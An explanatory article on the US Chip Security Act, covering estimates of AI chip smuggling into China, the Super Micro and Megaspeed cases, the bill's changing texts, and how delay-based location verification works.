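# The Chip Security Act and the dispute over verifying where AI chips are

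## AI chip smuggling and the argument for tracking chips

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would require the most powerful AI chips to have a way to confirm their location after export. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the House version. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Its supporters want it because many of these chips seem to have been smuggled into China despite US rules restricting their sale there.

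An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training and running a large AI model consists mostly of such calculations, and developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres to do them. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Buyers usually receive the chips already mounted in servers.

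### Where the paper trail stops

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the department began requiring a licence to send chips above certain levels of performance to China, and it tightened the rule a year later. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits, but it relented in July. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces this history and adds that the controls had loosened again by April 2026, at least on paper. Because the controls also depend on the destination, a company in Southeast Asia may be able to buy servers that a company in Shenzhen cannot, and smugglers exploit this difference.

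BIS knows a fair amount about the first sale. It has the licence application, if there was one, and can see the electronic filing that an exporter makes before shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes what happens afterwards. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others from the many small resellers around the world that a handful of large distributors supply. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert the chips, that is, to move them to a place or user that the export terms do not allow. Under BIS guidance, a seller who sees a red flag has to inquire, and cannot avoid liability by choosing not to find out.

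The foreign reseller is also liable, because US export controls still apply to the goods after they leave the country. Enforcing that liability depends heavily on another government's help, since BIS would need the company's records and perhaps an inspection abroad, and a criminal case would need an arrest and an extradition. Export filings record past shipments but don't show what is in a building today, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a data centre to log what is on its racks.

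The bureau also has little money. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the bureau's budget at $191 million, including about $55 million a year for export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had netted about $140 million from just three of the cases reported in the press. The Trump administration has since requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to close the gap.

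### How many chips

All published totals for smuggled chips are modelled estimates, because nobody has counted the chips. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled that year. Its 2025 study put the 2024 figure at around 140,000, the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS describes that figure as an extrapolation from known cases, not a sum of confirmed ones.

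CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and collects the results. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, order in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of the order. The inputs came largely from journalism. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s, and sellers who labelled shipments as tea or toys. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock in those listings implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

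Epoch AI later used two methods to estimate smuggling through the end of 2025. It measured the total in H100-equivalents, so one B200 counts as more than one H100.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI added up every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China. It then raised the result to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that a quarter of all smuggled chips are detected (with a range from 10% to 80%). Its median estimate was 530,000.

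The resale estimate was the number of dealers inside China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the inputs were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an upward adjustment for buyers who bypass dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Blending the two gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The table compares Epoch AI's yearly chip counts with those from CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter whose analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS figure into 2025.

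| Chips smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, median (90% interval) | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, median (90% interval) | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. They are closer to one estimate revised twice than to three separate estimates. Of the inputs on the diversion side, the detection rate affects Epoch AI's answer most, and it relies on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The blended interval is also narrower than the interval on either side. Epoch AI attributes this to averaging the two, but averaging justifies the extra precision only if the two sides' errors are independent, and both sides rely on some of the same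 news stories. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

The list of allegations has a further weakness: two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of its 282,000 H100-equivalents. The best-supported entry, the case of a firm called Hao Global, involves only 1,776 H100s, and a plea deal supports the belief that those chips reached China. It would be hard to argue from this list that smuggling is trivial, but just as hard to defend any particular total, which depends heavily on what became of the two big cases.

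### Super Micro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, who was still at large. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

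The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Southeast Asian company bought, though people often quote it as the value of what China received. Prosecutors allege that most of those purchases went to China, but the only diversion they give a dollar value for is about $510 million of servers over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The men's alleged deception of inspectors is the part of the case most relevant to tracking. They set up thousands of non-working replica servers in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and later used some of them again for the Commerce Department. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on the replicas. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. On this account, an inspector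 who reads serial numbers off stickers cannot be sure that the servers are genuine.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish Liaw's guilt or the dollar figures. Liaw denies the charges, and *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gives March 2027 as the new trial date. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

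The evidence on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch AI uses, found that the firm had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, are unaccounted for, but this does not show that they are in China. They might be in storage, in transit or at an unlisted site. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

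US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the firm that same month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) made the investigation officially public on 17 November 2026. Six days later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence for any US-controlled goods and should expect to be refused. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), is based on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, and contains no finding that diversion took place.

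Megaspeed says it obeys the export controls. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had investigated the firm's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, though its inquiry into the company continues, AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported. On 1 December 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) still listed no public charges. The public record does not show where 50,000 chips are, even after a physical inspection and two and a half years since the US inquiry began in 2024.

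### Chips as fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for knowing where chips are, calling for states to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They argue that governments have kept nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare largely by restricting the ingredients, and that computing power, or "compute", is a similar ingredient for AI. The more compute goes into a model, the more capable it tends to be, much as a weapon's yield depends on the quantity of fissile material in it. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. A government can hope to count chips because they are physical objects made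 by a complicated and centralised supply chain, whereas algorithms and data can leak electronically.

Under the proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record might earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Additional enforcement officers would compare the declared inventory with the chips in the building, with help from tamper-evident cameras. Somebody would also verify the disposal of chips at the end of their life, so that supposedly discarded chips did not return to the market.

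Hendrycks and colleagues regard features inside the chip as a supplement to export controls. They propose new firmware, the code closest to the hardware, that would let a chip establish its location by timing signals from known landmarks. A chip might also disable itself after crossing a forbidden border, stop working unless it regularly received a fresh authorisation, or connect only to other chips on an approved list. They expect these features to leave smugglers with fewer working chips, but not to provide perfect security.

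The comparison with uranium is strongest on supply. Few companies can produce chips or uranium at the quality that matters, and both take a large industrial effort. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a reporting function can be built into them but not into uranium. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that chip hardware can include security mechanisms.

The comparison with nuclear material is weaker beyond that point. Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's stock, which puts the total at around 22 million, nearly all of it doing ordinary commercial work. Nuclear inspectors look for quantities close to what one bomb needs. Chips have no such threshold, since a few hundred missing H100s are too few to train a leading model, and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as methods improve. Running a finished model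 also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a terrorist group with a copy of a dangerous model might need very little hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues treat that danger separately, as a matter of securing the models themselves.

Chips, unlike uranium, can also be used from another country. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, where every chip would pass a location check. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit such rentals.

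The largest difference is political. Nuclear controls work as well as they do because most states, including rivals, agreed to them. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar bargain in mind. They aim their nonproliferation measures chiefly at terrorists and small pariah states, rely on deterrence to restrain great powers, and hope that China would come to guard its own chips as the United States guards its. But the American chip controls mainly target China. Selling the restricted chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI, and it is difficult to see why Beijing would help enforce rules meant to hold it back. The analogy therefore makes a fair case for keeping records of chips, but it does less to show that the records would stay accurate when the state receiving smuggled chips does not want to cooperate.

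### Telling a small agency where to look

A more modest argument, which requires no view about superintelligence, is that location data would help BIS decide where to inspect, since it has few inspectors and many chips to track. CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China. Such checks would replace some of the guesswork in estimates of smuggling with data. They would also identify which chips had gone missing, and BIS could use the serial numbers to trace the exporter and the companies that handled the chips later. CNAS thought BIS could start without a new law by making periodic proof of location a condition of export licences.

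Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining remote checks with existing inspections. The remote checks, which time a chip's reply to a signal, would run continuously, and an anomaly would prompt a video inspection or a visit. The Super Micro case shows the appeal of this approach, since a replica with the right sticker can fool an inspector but cannot send a reply that only the real chip can produce. In the Megaspeed case, replies from the 50,000 missing chips might have shown within days whether they were in Southeast Asia.

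A missing response to a location check would have established much less than a response. Chips do not respond while they are in crates, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that the method reveals little while chips are in shipment or in a warehouse, which is when the Super Micro servers were allegedly diverted. BIS would learn of a problem only when a chip failed to appear where its owner had promised to install it. That would still be a good lead compared with what the existing paper trail provides. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, instead proposes addressing diversion in transit with certified distributors, approved logistics companies and digital shipping documents, all of which could operate alongside location checks.

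The White House took up the enforcement argument in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations for federal agencies, called on the Commerce Department and White House science and security officials to explore with industry using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan also recommended closer work with the intelligence agencies on chip diversion, and more monitoring in high-risk countries where BIS has no officer. It set no deadline and placed no duty on chip makers, while Cotton's bill would create such a duty.

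## What the bill would require, and how its text changed

Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 8 May 2025, as S. 1705. Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists Foster and six others as original co-sponsors, who together with Huizenga make four Republicans and four Democrats. House drafters have since rewritten the bill several times, so a description of one version is often wrong about the next. As introduced, the bill would have required every covered chip to have a way to verify its location. Under the June 2026 House text, the Commerce Department could accept an on-site audit instead.

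### The bill as introduced

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text of S. 1705, identifies the chips it covers by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes that BIS uses to sort controlled goods. It lists 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced chips and the computers built around them, along with two related codes and any successor or substantially similar code. It does not exempt chips designed for uses other than data centres.

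The bill's main provision would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require covered products to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The mechanism would have to be in place before anyone exported the product, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a foreign country. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The bill does not prescribe a technique, but it requires one that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, which suggests methods that already exist.

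Separately, holders of an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell the head of BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the licensed location, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. Faking the chip's location counts as tampering. This duty depends on what the exporter happens to learn.

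The bill would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to directly verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and make licence holders supply the information for that record.

Finally, Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checking what a chip is computing) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. They would have to assess what each method costs, whether it creates new security holes, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it at scale. Any mechanisms the Secretary judged appropriate would become mandatory for exports within another two years.

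Foster had planned a stronger bill. Reuters reported in 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting up if they were not properly licensed. The introduced bill kept the tracking but left disabling chips as a topic for study.

### Audits become an option

The first large rewrite came two months later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text dated 15 July, moved the deadline for both location verification and reporting from 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording can cover measures that are not part of the chip itself, and the draft lists measures of that kind.

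The list has four entries:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, provided the Secretary finds that it has kept continuous and secure control of them;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, exchanges signals with the chip;
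- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can verify location with significant confidence.

An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore certify its own chips without any of them answering a signal.

The July draft also added the clause on kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that undermines its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The draft dropped workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips from the study, ruled out any mandate for hardware-based location verification, and exempted companies that only manufacture chips designed by others.

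The kill-switch clause specifies that the Act does not require kill switches, but it does not ban them. Commerce would keep whatever authority it has under other export-control law. The clause was still a clear retreat from Foster's original plan.

Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to that year's NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, kept the one-year deadline, the four methods and the kill-switch clause. The text was visibly unfinished. It still contained a bracketed query about what record Commerce was supposed to keep, and it gave the department two years to complete a study but only one year to report its results. The amendment also let Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips outside the rules were undermining the Act's goals, but only after the department had tried extending US controls to those chips. This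 version did not become law, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee took the bill up again the following spring.

### "Reliable verification"

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

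The text that won this unanimous vote no longer had location verification as its main duty. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new clause, which would require every covered chip abroad to have, within a year, a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally moved the chip to a "destination of concern". The duty applied "to the maximum extent practicable". The list of mechanisms still included periodic audits and ping-based checks.

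This is a different question from where a chip is, because a chip moved from its licensed address in Malaysia to an unlicensed one in Thailand would be in the wrong place but might not be in a destination of concern. The main duty also no longer includes the word "before", so the mechanism need not be in place when the chip leaves the United States. That change makes sense once audits count, since nobody can audit a chip at its destination before it arrives.

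The committee's text had stricter reporting requirements than the 2025 versions. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring that BIS be notified if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted. A chip that stopped responding would therefore eventually trigger a report, whereas under the 2025 wording an exporter could wait for credible information that might never arrive.

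The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's text would cost the federal government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Roughly $2 million a year would not pay for many overseas inspectors, so if audits became the main verification method, companies or outside auditors would probably have to carry out most of them.

Huizenga loosened the bill again in an amendment dated 28 June 2026, written for the fiscal 2027 NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment, recommend mechanisms to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. The main duty now applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations", so Commerce would largely define its own obligation. It would have to recommend something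 that detects smuggling effectively but is also technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. The final rule "may include" the reporting requirement that the March text made compulsory.

Other provisions of the June amendment would strengthen the bill in some ways and loosen it in others. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could demand records from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips, whereas the 2025 texts covered only licence holders. But it could also accept attestations from any organisation it considers reliable, American or not, and could waive the requirements on 30 days' notice to Congress if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The amendment excludes chips inside the United States, ordinary central processors, network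 switches and anything not meant for a data centre.

The kill-switch clause now says the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully" undermine a chip's cybersecurity; the word "meaningfully" is new. The hardware clause changed more. The 2025 drafts excluded a mandate for any "hardware-based" location check, while the June amendment excludes only a mandate for physical changes to hardware. The newer wording would make it easier to require a check that relied on a secret key already stored in the chip.

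| Text | Deadline for main rule | What the mechanism must verify | Audits listed | Kill-switch clause | Reports to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Location | No | No | Required, on credible information |
| July 2025 draft | One year | Location | Yes | Yes | Required, on credible information |
| August 2025 amendment | One year | Location | Yes | Yes | Required, on credible information |
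| March 2026 committee text | One year | Illegal diversion | Yes | Probably | Required, when verification fails |
| June 2026 amendment | One year | Illegal diversion | Yes | Yes | At Commerce's discretion |

The 2026 wording lets Commerce require electronic location checks but does not itself oblige anyone to use them. A mechanism has to enable "reliable verification", and Commerce could reasonably decide that an inspector reading serial numbers does not meet that standard, given the replica servers in the Super Micro case. It could then require signals from resellers in high-risk countries and accept attestations from large American cloud companies. But if Commerce preferred audits everywhere, it could point out that Congress had put them first on the bill's list. Electronic checks had already become optional by July 2025, when the list appeared, about eight months before the committee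 adopted the phrase "reliable verification".

Supporters of the bill accept this reading. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, stresses that it mandates no specific technology and that audits protect "air-gapped" data centres, which are not connected to outside networks and so could not answer a remote signal. But descriptions based on the 2025 wording persist. An alert from the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), issued the day before the committee vote, combined the two versions by saying that chips would need location verification before export, to ensure reliable verification of diversion. In November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, described the bill as adding "geotracking requirements", though it also called ping-based checks the toughest option, which implies that easier ones exist.

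### The defence bill

A bill with unanimous committee support can still fail because floor time runs out, while the NDAA passes nearly every year. The armed services committees approved their versions for fiscal 2027 in June 2026, by 44 to 12 in the House and 18 to 9 in the Senate, MeriTalk reported. The full House later passed its bill. Huizenga's June text was offered as an amendment to the House bill, but an offered amendment is not necessarily adopted, and reports of the negotiation place the Chip Security Act on the Senate side.

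There, senators planned to use the manager's amendment, a package of additions that the leaders of a bill put forward together. A news item of 15 July, reprinted as the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), said that the package would contain the Chip Security Act and two other bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in decisions on exporting AI chips to countries such as China, and the Senate version would ban sales of the most advanced chips to them for 18 months.
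- The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The item describes the Chip Security Act only as requiring businesses to track their AI chips abroad, which leaves open the important question of whether senators were working from Cotton's original or one of the House texts.

Within days, a spokesperson for China's embassy rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the NDAA, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The more immediate obstacle was in the Senate, where Democrats had voted on 14 July against opening debate on the NDAA because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with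 a Senate committee's version. Newsroom America's November summary described the Chip Security Act as still "under consideration" for the Senate text.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, refers to a "slate of bills" restricting chip sales to China without naming them. The Chip Security Act is very likely among them, given the July package. Scott's view is particularly important because the Senate had referred Cotton's bill to his committee, so he would be well placed to object to its inclusion.

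As of early December, Congress had not published a final NDAA text containing the bill, and it could still be left out. Lawmakers dropped an earlier measure on chip sales, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised it and met President Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. That act would have made Nvidia and its competitor AMD offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. If the Chip Security Act is also dropped, it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes some other way, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

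### The case that it is too weak

Rehman, who supports tracking chips and claims no legal expertise, thinks the March text gives smugglers too much warning. It calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits alongside the scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections. The Super Micro allegations support this, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with replicas before an audit. Rehman concedes that the word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits. Commerce could require them by regulation, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

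Rehman's other main complaint is that the revised timetable is too slow. If the bill became law in December 2026, the main requirement could arrive as late as December 2027, six months after the original deadline. At Epoch AI's median rate for 2025, smugglers would move around 140,000 chips in those six months, though no rule would stop all of them. Improved mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to require them. The original bill allowed three years in total and obliged Commerce to require a suitable mechanism if it found one, while the 2026 texts leave that step optional.

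How much this matters depends partly on how soon one expects dangerous AI systems, and Rehman expects them before some of these deadlines. A practical argument for the longer period is that six months is very little time to propose a technical rule, hear from the companies affected and finish it. The deadlines are upper limits, and Rehman advises American readers to press Commerce to act well before them. Rehman also wants the register of exported chips to be mandatory. Cotton's first text already left the register to the Secretary's discretion, so the rewriting did not introduce that weakness.

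Foster plans a stricter bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, restoring the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out. With location checks, authorities can learn that a chip may have been diverted, but someone then has to find it. A chip that needed a valid licence to run would be worth much less to a smuggler even if nobody ever found it. The licence requirement would also be very close to the kill switch that House drafters have been careful not to require since July 2025, so Foster would have to win the argument over kill switches that the current bill was written to avoid.

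## How signal delay can show where a chip is

The ping-based check is the only named method on the House drafts' list in which the chip itself supplies evidence of where it is. Researchers usually call it delay-based location verification. The landmark server sends the chip a signal, times the reply and calculates how far away the chip could be. The result is much less precise than a GPS position but much harder to fake.

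### Why GPS is not enough

A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals. Those signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Even with good reception, BIS would have to trust the position reported by a device in the hands of the person it suspects.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the price of faking a GPS signal as low as $200. Methods that locate a device from nearby phone masts or wifi routers have similar weaknesses, and would typically need an antenna on the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* counts GPS among the relatively mature ways to track a chip. GPS is mature, but it was refined mainly among users who wanted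 to know their own location, whereas smugglers want to hide a chip's location.

Signal delay is more secure than GPS or phone masts but much less precise. IAPS puts typical precision at 3 to 100 metres for GPS, 50 to 500 metres for phone masts in most cities, and 10 to 1,000 kilometres for signal delay. It therefore distinguishes finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world, which still had unresolved difficulties in 2024, from confirming that a chip is outside a restricted country, which is easier. IAPS thought chip designers should probably add the second ability as soon as possible.

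### From a reply time to a distance

A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature is a form of attestation: it proves which chip replied, and that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one.
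3. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. It uses its own clock, so the chip's clock does not matter.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The conversion is one line of arithmetic:

**distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for 100 km of distance.

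Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. It might still be in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island rather than in Johor.

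If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may have moved, or it may still be in Johor behind a congested connection. A slow reply therefore cannot show whether the chip is in China, although a fast enough one can rule that out.

This calculation uses the speed of signals in fibre, which is an assumption. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300,000 km per second. At that speed, a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds could be up to 300 km away, and a reply from Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds. The Johor chip would pass at either speed.

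| Round-trip time | Greatest distance in fibre | What it means for the Johor chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 ms | 80 km (50 miles) | In or near southern Johor or Singapore |
| 2 ms | 200 km | Not in China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Shenzhen just becomes possible |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Nothing either way |

Supporters of the bill have claimed an accuracy of about 50 miles. Achieving that with one landmark requires a reply in under about 0.8 milliseconds. In practice, the landmark has to be well within 50 miles of the chip, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay, and each millisecond of processing along the way adds 100 km to the distance limit.

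Several landmarks can locate a chip more precisely than one. If two landmarks are 300 km apart, with the chip midway between them, and each gets a reply in 1.6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 160 km of both. That limits it to an area about 20 km wide and 110 km long. This precision requires landmarks on both sides of the chip and fairly direct cables to each, which is easier to arrange in Germany than in Southeast Asia.

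### On a real network

An unsigned proposal with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how an operator might run such checks at scale. The operator would rent landmark servers from cloud companies, placing more of them near the borders of restricted countries. The landmarks would first ping one another. Because their positions are known, these pings would show how delay relates to distance on the local network. The landmarks would repeat the measurements regularly as the network changed.

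Owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server would relay the messages and the AI chip would provide the signature. Each landmark would typically take 20 measurements and keep the shortest, since congestion can only delay a reply. The operator would flag a chip only if suspicious readings persisted for hours or days.

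The formula above gives a hard limit on distance. The proposal's calibration instead uses a curve that covers about 95% of the observed pairs of delay and distance, which produces a smaller and more useful area but will sometimes exclude the true location. That seems a good compromise for a first check of thousands of chips. In a criminal case, prosecutors would want the hard limit or, preferably, the physical chip.

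The proposal's accuracy figures come from earlier research on locating computers over the internet. Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Because these are medians, half the estimates were further off. Europe and the United States have unusually dense networks, whereas the smuggling cases centre on Southeast Asia. In less developed networks, according to the proposal, an internet provider may route domestic traffic through another country, which makes a nearby chip look distant. The proposal says accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

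There is less evidence from AI chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald report that a prototype they call rudimentary worked on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so an operator might not need to build a special network. Neither account names the team or gives the reply times and distances it measured. The prototype therefore supports the claim that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but not any claim about how accurately the method can locate the chip.

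*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the same demonstration and says the method can identify the country without changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further and calls location verification "proven technology", but it is only partly proven. The physics is well established and the chips already hold the necessary keys, but no large trial has been publicly reported in the countries where BIS most needs to verify location.

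### What it would cost

The most often quoted cost estimates come from the 2024 IAPS study, but later works do not quote them consistently. The study's summary says a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate computing power, gives the same total for a network of "several dozen" landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same study, give under $1 million for the firmware alone and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer breaks the landmark cost down as 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year.

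These figures cannot all describe the same system. At $25,000 each, three dozen servers would cost $900,000 in their first year, leaving almost nothing of the smaller total for firmware or later years. That total might be enough for a few landmarks around the riskiest borders. For worldwide coverage, the larger total is the safer estimate, and it is consistent with AI Frontiers' report that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy globally.

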